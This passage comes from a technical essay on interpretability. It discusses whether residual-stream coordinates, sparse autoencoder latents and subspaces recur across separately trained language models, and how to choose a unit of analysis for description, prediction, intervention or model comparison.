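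De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of test to language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied the coordinates of the residual stream, which aren't strictly neurons. They ran pairs of models on 627 sentences and matched each coordinate in one model with its most strongly correlated coordinate in the other. They then measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's coordinates.

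The original coordinates correlated slightly more than the rotated ones in all 12 comparisons, averaging 0.27 against 0.25. For two runs of Pythia-160M with different seeds, the original coordinates correlated at 0.30, and rotation reduced this by a similar amount. A rotation chosen to maximise agreement did much better than either, so the original coordinates are far from the best available.

These results count slightly against McCann's claim that separate runs differ by a random rotation. If they did, rotating one again at random should make no difference on average. The preference for the original axes was close to zero in untrained Pythia models and grew during training, mostly after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam training algorithm may be responsible. Another possible cause is that some coordinates receive most of their input from a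 few MLP neurons that recur across models.

The comparison gives only modest support to studying single coordinates in language models. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes come much closer to the best possible agreement in image networks and in the parts of the brain that process sensory input. The choice of unit may therefore depend partly on the kind of network.

### Subspaces that recur when directions do not

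Even when latents don't recur, the subspace they span might, as Gerasimov and colleagues proposed for unstable latents. Three dimensions are enough for this to happen. Suppose that one SAE has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and a second SAE has latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

These three directions are also perpendicular to one another. Each has a cosine of at most 0.67 with any axis, so none of the latents counts as recurring at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

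A subspace is easier to reproduce than a direction, but part of the improvement is automatic. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two $r$-dimensional subspaces, a common measure of their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{r}\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

which is the average share of a direction in one subspace that lies in the other. For two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the expected overlap is $r/d$. Two random planes in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream would overlap by only 0.003, but two random 500-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 0.65. The whole space always matches itself perfectly, and tells us nothing. Subspaces are therefore only useful as units if they are small and agree much better than this.

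They don't necessarily recur across model runs either, as Wang and colleagues' strict test on groups of neurons in image networks showed.

A stronger reason to use subspaces is that models seem to represent some concepts as shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. No direction in the circle's plane is special, so it makes sense to treat the plane or the circle itself as the unit. De Varda and colleagues note that researchers already use such shapes to find features and to steer models.

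*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that ordinary features can also produce these shapes if their activations are correlated. In its experiments, small sets of latents reproduced curved arrangements of dates and colours. For example, each point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle is a sum of four fixed directions (right, left, up and down), weighted by the activations $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\cos\theta)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sin\theta)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\sin\theta)$, at most two of which are nonzero at once.

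So a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model lacks directional features. But rotating all four directions by the same angle gives another set that works equally well. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, because opposite directions can cancel. The plane is therefore well defined, but the four features aren't unless something else in the model favours particular directions.

### Why a good label is weak evidence

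People often judge a unit by whether they can say what it responds to. This helps in choosing which units to read, but latents from networks with shuffled or random weights can also get high-scoring labels. The usual tests check whether a label predicts which text a unit fires on, not whether the model uses the unit.

Labels can also make a breakdown into smaller parts look better than it is. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the parts their meta-SAE found for a latent, and asked it to pick the original latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the other four options were random latents. "Sports activities" and "words starting with 'R'" would probably be enough to pick out rugby, even if they captured only a small part of the rugby latent. Choosing between latents for rugby, rowing and running would be a harder test.

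### Choosing a unit for the job

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers use units for different jobs. A unit can be good for one and poor for another.

To describe what a layer represents, researchers need units that people can understand and that reconstruct most of the activations with only a few active at a time. Latents did much better than neurons in the blind ratings of 2023. Two quite different dictionaries can both describe a layer usefully, so the set of features doesn't need to be unique for this purpose.

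If the aim is prediction, such as detecting when a text is about medicine, accuracy on new examples is what matters. The obvious comparison is a classifier trained directly on the activations. According to Arora and colleagues, such supervised methods often outperform SAEs. A latent that predicts well is useful even if it appears in only one SAE, although other researchers would need that SAE to repeat the result.

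Choosing a unit to intervene on requires causal evidence, which comes from changing the unit and measuring the effect on the output, as with the neuron that controls state capitals. A good label or a high decoder cosine cannot replace this test, and many latents that match across SAE seeds have noticeably different effects when researchers remove them. Neurons are convenient because changing one introduces no reconstruction error, but a feature spread over many neurons may be easier to change through a latent or a subspace.

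Of these jobs, only comparing models requires units that recur across model runs. Testing for recurrence requires activation correlations on the same text, a chance level for each kind of unit and, for latents, a comparison with SAEs retrained on the same model. A small circuit in one network can't provide evidence of recurrence, even if it explains that network accurately.
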